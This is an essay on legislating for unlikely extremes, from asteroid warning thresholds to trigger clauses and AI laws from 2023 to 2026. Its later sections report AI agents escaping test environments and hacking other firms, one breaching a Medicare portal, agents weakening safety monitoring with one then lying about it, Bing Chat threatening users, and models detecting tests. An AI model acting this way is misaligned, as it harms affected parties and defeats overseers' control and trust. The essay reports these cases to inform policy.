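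Asteroid defence is the best working example of preparation for an unlikely extreme. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids*, Congress told NASA in 1998 to find 90% of nearby objects at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and NASA reached that target. A 2005 law, reproduced in the US Code's *Near-Earth Objects* (2018), set a goal of finding 90% of those at least 140 metres wide, which could devastate a region, by the end of 2020.

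NASA has found only about half as many asteroids as the law required. *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets*, by the agency's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General, describes the reasons. In 2014 one full-time employee was overseeing the search. NASA created a planetary defence office in 2016, but after a retirement it was again down to one full-time federal employee, with fewer than ten others helping part-time. A new space telescope should complete the catalogue 10 to 12 years after launch. The auditors expect it to launch in 2028, while Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* gives September 2027, so NASA will probably finish 17 to 20 years late. The law's requirement that NASA report its progress made the shortfall visible but didn't fund a telescope.

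The international thresholds have worked better. Two groups share the work. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) consists of observatories and astronomers, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) consists of space agencies. They agreed on the following levels, which appear with their reasons in SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018):

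| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomers warn governments | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Governments plan for damage on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| Space agencies plan a mission | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

The 1% level is a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late. Planning on the ground can wait until the probability reaches 10%, because by then astronomers can say roughly which places are at risk. Space agencies start at a lower probability and much further ahead, since a mission to study or deflect an asteroid may take decades to prepare. The group set the 20-metre limit after an object about 18 metres wide did surprising damage in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013.

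The first real test came when a telescope in Chile spotted the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. A month later, the estimated chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 passed 1%. Three centres calculated the figure independently. Once they agreed, the network issued its first formal warning, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), on 29 January, when the estimate was 1.3%.

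On 4 February the astronomers decided to formally notify governments again if the chance of impact rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April (IAWN, 2025). Space agencies met over the next two days and concluded that it was too early to act, because their size threshold was 50 metres and the asteroid could have been anywhere from 40 to 90 metres (SMPAG, *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*, 2025).

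The chance of impact peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. It was below 1% by 21 February and 0.004% two days later, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the all-clear on 24 February. The chance rose before it fell because each new observation narrowed the band of places where the asteroid might be in 2032. Earth took up a growing share of the band while still inside it, and the risk almost vanished when the band shrank past Earth. The astronomers had told colleagues on 4 February that the figure would probably fall below 0.1%.

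If the estimates are accurate, about 99 of every 100 objects that just cross the 1% threshold will miss. The system can tolerate these false alarms because the first response is only a letter and more telescope time. In March 2025 the James Webb Space Telescope measured the asteroid at about 60 metres, as IAWN's *2024 YR4* records. At that size, the space agencies would have had to start planning a mission if the chance of impact had stayed above 1%. They had agreed on that rule years earlier, so they wouldn't have had to argue about it during the scare.

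### Triggers for technologies that people control

Technology policy can't copy this system exactly, because experts' estimates of the risk can differ a hundredfold. A law shouldn't impose a restriction when the risk of catastrophe reaches 1%, since nobody could show that it had. The trigger should be something people can observe, such as a test result or a particular kind of accident. People often call a rule with a trigger an *if-then commitment*.

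Drafters have to know which extreme outcome a trigger is supposed to detect. In its 2026 paper on adaptive regulation, the GW Regulatory Studies Center recommends specifying the extreme outcomes first, then using scenarios to imagine them. Without that step, legislators are likely to choose whatever is easy to count. Winter and Bullock give the example of a vetoed Californian AI bill that covered only models costing over $100 million to train. A few months later, a Chinese company built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million.

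The paper also warns about *reactive* risks, which arise when companies or users evade or oppose a rule. Unlike asteroids, companies can change their behavior to stay below a threshold, as the French companies that stopped growing at 49 employees did. A developer might stop just below a limit, split one product into two, or avoid running a test that would reveal a danger. Since some people will get around any rule, the paper recommends that regulators plan to cope with harm as well as prevent it. A trigger is harder to evade if the regulator can run its own tests.

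False alarms matter more when they lead to a restriction rather than a letter. Suppose 1% of new products are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. Only about 15% of the flagged products are dangerous. If a second, independent test of the same quality also flags a product, the chance that it is dangerous rises to about 77%. But a law that requires both flags will miss 19% of the dangerous products instead of 10%. It therefore makes sense to respond to the first flag with a light, temporary measure, such as closer inspection, and to save the severe restriction for the second.

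A trigger that fires only when the harm occurs is too late to help. Drafters should work out how long officials would need to respond and choose a warning sign that appears at least that long before the harm. If a danger has no earlier sign, they have to choose between restricting the technology in advance and accepting the risk.

### Expiry dates, reviews and delegated powers

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It is most useful for temporary restrictions because it makes them much less likely to become permanent. In the two-period example, a one-period ban with a 60% chance of becoming permanent was worth less than full use.

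A sunset clause can fail to end temporary powers or can end protections that are still needed. In 2001 the US Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Federal rules on protecting chemical plants from terrorists lapsed in July 2023 because Congress failed to renew them, although nobody had shown that the danger was over. Rules against an unlikely catastrophe are especially likely to lapse this way, since every quiet year makes renewal seem less urgent. Restrictions should therefore expire by default, but accident reporting and expert staff should not. Losing them would save little and leave the legislature without evidence for deciding whether to renew anything else.

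Scheduled review keeps a rule in force while officials check whether it works. The GW Regulatory Studies Center would make such adaptive regulation the default for emerging technologies. *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation* supports this approach by rejecting the assumption that a diligent agency could get a rule right the first time.

A review depends on the evidence collected for it. *Evidence-First Regulation* proposes that an agency making a rule should separate three things: what it can reasonably estimate, what it must learn by observation, and what is a value judgment. For a restriction on a new drug factory, these might be the cost of the equipment, the number of leaks, and how much risk the neighbours should bear. Reviewers could then check the first two against what happened and leave the third to elected politicians. Reviews still do little if the agency is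 short of staff or the industry has grown strong enough to block changes.

Legislatures can also *delegate* details to an agency. Winter and Bullock favour this for technical definitions, because an agency can update a definition much faster than a legislature can pass a bill. They accept that delegation makes decisions less democratic and that the US Supreme Court has been limiting it. The legislature could sensibly decide what people may be forced to do and let the agency decide how to measure the conditions.

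Emergency powers need the tightest limits. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave them out of their proposals, although a fast-moving catastrophe might call for them. They cite a dispute in which, in their view, the US Department of War used powers intended for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. A power to stop a dangerous technology should therefore apply only to specific activities, expire within weeks unless legislators extend it, and allow the people affected to challenge it in court.

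### Bills written before anyone needs them

A legislature that isn't ready to pass a restriction can still draft one. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in the US in 2023, so a country can't count on writing and passing good legislation during a crisis. Drafting a bill in advance at least gets the writing done, and it lets committees hold hearings, agencies estimate the cost, and companies point out mistakes before a crisis begins.

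Politicians may also use a crisis to pass a bad bill that was prepared in advance. The Patriot Act, signed 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, included powers that officials had previously sought without success. Publishing a draft bill before a crisis gives opponents time to object, and giving someone the job of revising it every few years keeps it up to date as the technology changes.

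An enacted law with a trigger is more certain to take effect than a draft bill, because it doesn't need a vote in an emergency. But companies start planning around it at once, and the legislators who pass it know less than people will when it is triggered. A narrow restriction with a clear trigger is a good candidate for early enactment. If legislators can't yet describe the activity they might have to restrict, they should keep the bill in draft.

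### Planning for the good extreme

Governments that prepare only for disaster may be unready for a technology that suddenly produces enormous wealth. Its owners would have a strong reason to resist sharing that wealth, and the means to do so.

Researchers including Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn proposed in 2020 that AI companies adopt a *windfall clause*. A company would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high level, such as 1% of the world's economic output, which is now more than $1.1 trillion. Agreement is easier beforehand because the expected cost is so low. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of making a $2 trillion profit in a year and promises 20% of everything above $1.2 trillion. The expected cost is $3.2 billion when the company makes the promise, but the actual cost is $160 billion if it earns the profit.

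That is also its weakness, since the company will then have $160 billion to gain by escaping it. It could move profits to a subsidiary, or it might have become too powerful for a court to control. Companies that never signed would owe nothing. A tax with the same threshold would cover every company within one country, though companies could still move profits abroad.

Public wealth funds have a better record. In 1976, the year before oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues into a permanent fund. Residents have received dividends since 1982. Norway's parliament created its oil fund in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. Both places set the main rule for their fund before most of the money arrived. But oil is easier to tax than software because wells can't move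 to another jurisdiction.

A public fund could instead buy shares in companies developing the technology. The shares would pay most in the utopian future and little in the others, so the fund wouldn't need a trigger. But the government would profit from the companies it regulates, which might make it reluctant to stop them. An independent board could reduce that conflict without removing it.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest a way for people with different politics to discuss such policies. They ask how superintelligent AI should change the emphasis each person already gives to equality, for example, rather than what amount of equality is correct. If someone's present emphasis is *X* and the special circumstances are *Y*, their new emphasis is *f*ᵧ(*X*). The method is useful only if *f* follows a similar pattern for many starting views.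 They call this a *vector field* approach because it shows the direction each view should move.

"Public Policy and Superintelligent AI" groups its policy aims under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Efficiency includes using the technology's full potential soon enough for people alive today to benefit, while avoiding destruction by AI, failures of global coordination, and turbulence. Legislators need to consider these aims together when drafting a law, because one that prevents disaster but leaves licence applications unanswered for years would still fail to deliver timely benefits. Someone who cares about extremely good outcomes should object to that delay as strongly as to an unsafe product.

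The vector field argument works fairly well for sharing. A socialist and a libertarian may disagree about taxing ordinary profits, but if output grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would equal everything the economy produces now. Owners would then have to sacrifice much less to give everyone a comfortable income, so even people who give equality little weight have reason to accept more sharing than they would today.

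### A model statute for an invented technology

Suppose companies are developing *fabricators*, machines that make parts for other machines. They will most likely be better versions of existing factory tools. In the utopian case they make most goods almost free, and in the catastrophic case they copy themselves outdoors and nobody can stop them. A staged law might read as follows:

1. The purposes of this Act are to keep fabricators from copying themselves beyond human control, and to share the gains if they make most goods almost free.
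2. A fabricator's *self-build share* is the percentage of its own parts that it can make without human help. The Fabricator Agency sets the test and may revise it after public comment. Only the legislature may change the percentages in this Act.
3. From today, makers must test every new model, report its self-build share before selling it, and report any unplanned copying within three days. No employer may punish a worker for telling the Agency about a serious danger. The Agency must employ at least 20 technical staff, test machines itself, and fund research on stopping runaway machines.
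4. Once two independent laboratories confirm that a model has reached 50%, anyone who runs that model must keep it in an enclosed site. The Agency must publish an emergency plan within 90 days.
5. Once they confirm that a model has reached 90%, nobody may run it without a licence. The Agency must grant a licence if the machine depends on a part that it can't make and the applicant passes a containment test. It must decide within 120 days and give reasons.
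6. If a fabricator copies itself outside an enclosed site, the Agency may order all fabricators above 50% to stop for 30 days. Only the legislature may extend the order, by up to 90 days at a time. Any owner may challenge it in court.
7. The restrictions in sections 4 and 5 expire three years after they first bind anyone, unless the legislature renews them. Section 3 continues. Every five years an independent reviewer must report on accidents, costs, delayed products and evasion.
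8. A company whose yearly profits from fabricators exceed 0.5% of national income must pay 30% of the excess into a public fund. An independent board divides half of that money equally among residents and invests the rest.

In the ordinary future, the best machines never exceed a self-build share of 30%. Makers file their reports and the Agency pays its staff, but the restrictions never limit anyone. The five-year review may recommend cutting the paperwork.

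In the utopian future, makers reach 50% and then 90%, and the Agency licenses machines that need one part from outside. Suppose a company earns $550 billion a year in a country with a national income of $30 trillion and 340 million people. It pays $120 billion into the fund, and each resident receives about $176 that year. Cheap goods would probably matter far more to most people than the dividend. If competition kept prices and profits low, the fund might receive nothing, which would not mean the policy had failed.

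The catastrophic future is the hardest test. If self-build shares rise slowly, sections 4 and 5 keep the most dangerous machines indoors and dependent on an outside part. But a maker might sell two machines, each with a self-build share of 45%, that can build each other. The Agency could close that gap under section 2 by testing machines together, if it noticed in time. If a laboratory raised the share from 40% to 100% in one step and the machine escaped that week, the only remaining defenses would be the emergency order and whatever the research had produced. The statute also does not apply to a machine that escapes in another country.

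The payoffs from the earlier comparison of decision rules show how much the outcome depends on whether the triggers fire in time. We assume that the duties in section 3 reduce the payoff by 0.1 in the ordinary future. We also assume that the restrictions work as well as safeguards imposed from the start if the triggers fire in time, and that the catastrophe is as bad as under free development if they don't.

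| Policy | Ordinary (97%) | Utopian (2%) | Catastrophic (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free development | 10 | 1,000 | −2,000 | 9.7 |
| Safeguards from the start | 9 | 900 | −800 | 18.73 |
| Statute, if triggers always work | 9.9 | 900 | −800 | 19.6 |
| Statute, if triggers fail one time in five | 9.9 | 900 | −1,040 | 17.2 |

Even with unreliable triggers, the statute is much better than free development. It is better than imposing the safeguards immediately only if the triggers work at least 93% of the time, which would be hard to achieve when testing for something that has never happened. The threshold is this high because the safeguards in the example cause a loss of only 1 in the ordinary future. If the loss were 4, the triggers would need to work only about 68% of the time.

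The legislature should therefore sort the restrictions by how much of a burden they would be if fabricators turned out to be ordinary. If most owners already keep their machines indoors, the rule about enclosed sites adds almost no burden and belongs in section 3, where it would also protect against a sudden jump. The licence could keep small workshops from using the best machines, so there is a stronger case for delaying it until a trigger is met.

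## AI legislation from 2023 to 2026

Legislators and companies have argued publicly since 2023 about when AI laws should become binding. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order under which the US Commerce Department would collect safety test results for the most capable models. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Since then, California, New York, the European Union and the White House have each acted at a different point and on different evidence.

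### How much evidence a law needs

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI's abilities grow quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which does not recommend any policy. It also finds that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so testers may miss a dangerous ability before release. This weakens the case for waiting, because more time will not necessarily bring better evidence.

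In a 2024 statement summarised by Stanford RegLab, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a "high evidentiary standard". They feared that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They also asked for more research, more transparency from developers and better monitoring of harms after release.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased, so governments that rely on it will neglect some dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, fixed Bing Chat after it threatened some users in 2023 but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study slow social changes less than effects they can measure in a laboratory. A good safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger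 flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence to delay regulation. They also found that five of the 2024 statement's 17 authors had ties to AI or technology companies that the statement did not disclose. These ties are a good reason to check the statement's argument more carefully, but they don't refute it. The dangers of tobacco and fossil fuels turned out to be real, so these two cases can't show how often a call for more evidence is mistaken.

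Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, much as a food regulator might ban an ingredient. *Process* regulation limits how they do it, much as a food regulator might require nutrition labels. A lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one.

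The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and many of the same co-authors later recommended that governments make large AI companies disclose more and protect outsiders who test models in good faith. Researchers from around the world also supported "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The main remaining dispute is about restrictions. Casper and colleagues call the burden of misplaced paperwork practically negligible. That is plausible for registering a model, but it understates the burden of an outside assessment that might delay a release.

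### California's two bills

The first major test was California's Senate Bill 1047. It would have required developers to keep the ability to turn their models off and to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

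Newsom (2024) agreed in his veto message that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but insisted that any law be based on "empirical evidence and science". He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of the large models. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms it addressed.

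Newsom's objections imply that the bill covered both too little and too much. They are good criticisms of its scope, but not of acting early. The safety plans would also have provided some of the evidence he wanted.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law mostly regulates process. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Newsom had criticised this kind of threshold in his veto, but a badly placed threshold does less damage in a law that mainly requires documents, so the two decisions are less inconsistent than they seem. Each year, starting by January 2027, a state department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions.

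The law's main weakness is that each company writes its own safety framework. The company must follow its framework, but no official has to approve it, and the law gives the state no power to block a release. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

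New York followed with the RAISE Act. The proposed version counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions, a narrower standard than California's, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

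These laws and bills define the danger differently:

| Law or bill | Status | What counts as a catastrophe | What developers must do before any harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure or a poorly supervised model's crimes | Follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and withhold it if the risk is unreasonable |
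| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, through help with weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, or escape from control | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a risk summary with each new model, and report regularly on risks from internal use |
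| New York RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | Signed with changes in December 2025 | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | Publish and follow a safety protocol |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | No fixed number, but "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | Test the model, assess and reduce the risks, and keep it secure |

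The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the EU has little power over laboratory accidents, where an extreme harm might begin, despite its strong powers over products. California's law does require large developers to report on the risks of models they use internally.

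### Whether a comprehensive law is premature

Some members of Congress wanted to bar the states from regulating AI for ten years. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, welcomed the result the next day but thought it was still too early for a comprehensive law. In *A Moving Target*, he points out that the EU first aimed its AI Act at finished applications, just before general-purpose models became more important. It then added rules based on the computing power used in training, just before developers began to improve models by letting them compute for longer while answering. He thinks SB 1047's thresholds would have had similar trouble.

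Leicht supports rules that make sense whatever the technology turns out to be, such as transparency requirements, but considers them too small for the problem. He also doubts that if-then laws would work. If the condition is vague, companies can't tell when the law will apply. If it is specific, they can train a model to stay below the threshold or to hide its abilities. Politicians also get little credit for a law that may do nothing for years.

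This political objection to triggers is serious. One answer is to combine triggers with duties that start immediately, as the fabricator statute does, so that legislators have something to show voters. That would not solve the measurement problem, which is a reason to pay for better tests before relying on triggers.

James Pethokoukis, who favours rapid technological progress, accepts in *Regulate AI now—or else?* (Faster, Please!) that the political pressure for regulation is real, but sees a case for keeping calm. He also describes a later essay in which Leicht argued that hands-off politics was failing, that regulation was inevitable, and that delay would only make it worse. Pethokoukis observes that the case for acting now assumes public opinion is unlikely to become calmer. If opinion does become calmer, a hurried law may needlessly entrench a mistake, but otherwise those who wait may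 leave the most frightened people to draft the law.

Colorado provides some evidence that laws can come too early. It passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker one based on notices to consumers, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had both sued over the original. The replacement may mean the first law was badly designed, or only that its opponents were powerful. It also shows that a legislature can sometimes correct an early law within two years.

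### One national rule or many state rules

After the Senate vote, the White House tried other ways to limit state AI laws. An executive order in December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a nonbinding framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It also called for laws to protect children, restrain electricity prices, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Most of these laws would address the expected effects of AI rather than unlikely but extreme ones.

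The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July, is closer to California's approach. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed *floor preemption* instead, under which the Act would override only state laws weaker than its own. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan's Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

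Companies reasonably complain about conflicting rules. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. Its chief economist estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster people would adopt AI.

The risk of federal preemption is that Congress will stop the states from acting and then fail to update its own law. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, as saying of a proposed three-year limit on state laws that "three years is a lifetime in AI". A federal minimum standard that states can exceed avoids this problem but makes the rules less uniform. Letting states try different rules also has some option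 value as long as nobody knows which ones work.

### The June 2026 directive

The most drastic American restriction so far was a Commerce Department order, not a new law. On 12 June 2026, the department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic then switched both models off for every customer. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, reports Anthropic's account that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that the risks were no different from those of models already on the market.

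The government never published the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), it was most likely based on a 2018 export law that lets officials privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. By 26 June the department had let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that the remaining controls would end too.

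The government acted quickly and reversed the order within three weeks, which limited the damage. But outsiders could not see what had triggered it, when it would end or what Anthropic had to fix. Some allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Hendrix notes that the Trump administration had earlier discarded the Biden-era scheme for collecting test results, which was designed to reveal this kind of risk. Just Security suggests that without broader safety rules, officials may be able to act only through private, one-off orders.

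This somewhat supports Leicht's later view that delay leads to worse policy, but it is a single case, and officials with a good law might still have issued a bad order. The only rules available were voluntary, because an executive order ten days earlier had set up nonbinding federal oversight of advanced models.

### Proposals to slow the technology down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

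The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord under which each company would monitor its models, have an internal team check its controls, hire an independent auditor, and report the results to a committee of its board. The accord suggests that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". It has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, *Robust Internal Control*, 2026). The accord might still produce useful evidence about how audits work, but companies can stop cooperating if an audit finds something serious.

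On 30 November Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the main proposals:

- Companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
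- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop an even stronger one.
- They would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

The waiting period would do little by itself. If safety research halved the risk every year, a wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce the risk by about 11% to 16%. Four 90-day waits, one per generation of models, would roughly halve it. The benefit would be smaller if companies did no extra safety work while they waited.

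Critics accuse Amodei of *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made this charge against the November plan, Axios reported. The charge has some force, because making every company wait equally long keeps the leader ahead, and large companies can more easily bear the cost of audits. But a government power to block models would threaten Anthropic as much as its rivals, and high thresholds can exempt small companies. Congress can reduce the risk of capture by having a public agency, rather than the companies, design the tests.

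Others think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, though he notes that Amodei presents the proposals as a minimum (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Amodei answers that halting development entirely is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and people would lose its benefits. A permanent ban, unlike one with a review date, would also rule out extremely good outcomes regardless of what people later learned about safety.

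Britain is trying to get international agreement first. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A common rule would reduce each country's fear of falling behind, but the Compact is still a plan.

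In the United States, Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. The Associated Press lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" among the leading ideas, but finds no consensus on which could pass. Trump still opposes anything that might hold the industry back. In a September poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

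### Whether AI's extremes are still unlikely

Advice for planning around unlikely extremes may no longer fit AI, because some of the people building it don't think disaster is unlikely. In 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. In its prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors of possible existential risks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

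These statements are weaker evidence than they sound. "Really badly" has no date or definition, and might include outcomes far short of extinction. Companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, and they can benefit commercially from making their products sound powerful. But a warning that invites regulation may not be good for business. The LEAP panel's median forecasts for a catastrophe by 2100 range from 2% to 10%, depending on the pace of progress, which still fits the premise.

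The incidents of 2026 are better evidence about smaller harms. NDTV Profit reports that agents from several AI companies hacked into other firms. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to the news site Information Age. In October, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent had then falsely denied it.

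These incidents should change some people's estimates of the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe, though they don't show that it will. An official who put the chance at 1%, and who thinks such incidents are three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, should now put it at about 3%. On the same assumption, someone who started at 3% should now say about 8.5%. The factor of three is only a guess, and people who think such incidents are equally likely in both worlds have no reason to change their estimate.

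Smaller disasters are not unlikely. The LEAP experts' 62% forecast for 2050 concerns disasters of broadly the size that California's law calls catastrophic. Legislators can deal with these through the ordinary tools of safety law, such as mandatory reporting, inspections, liability and insurance, without special rules for improbable events.

The reporting rules most urgently need fixing. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The monitoring cases might qualify, but a data breach like the Australian one, which injured nobody, probably would not. Near misses give governments warning with the least harm, so the threshold for reporting an incident should be much lower than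 the threshold for restricting a model.

If a global catastrophe is also fairly likely, the advice on restrictions changes more. In the invented example of free development, safeguards and a ban, safeguards were best when the chance of catastrophe was between about 0.25% and 3.3%. If that chance is 25% and the payoffs are the same, safeguards are better than a ban only if the chance of utopia is at least about 22%. If catastrophe and utopia each have a 25% chance, safeguards are worth 29.5, a ban is worth 0 and free development is worth −245. The choice between safeguards and a ban then depends heavily on how likely the great benefits are, which gets much less attention in these debates than the danger does.

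Waiting for a trigger also becomes harder to justify. When catastrophe had a 1% chance, a law with triggers was better than immediate safeguards if the triggers worked at least 93% of the time. With a 25% chance of each extreme, they would have to work more than 99.8% of the time, or more than 99% if the safeguards were four times as burdensome in the ordinary future. No existing test of AI models is nearly that reliable, especially when models can detect that they are being tested. Legislators who accept Amodei's estimate should therefore make safeguards binding now, while those who accept the panel's lower forecasts still have a case for triggers where a restriction would be burdensome.
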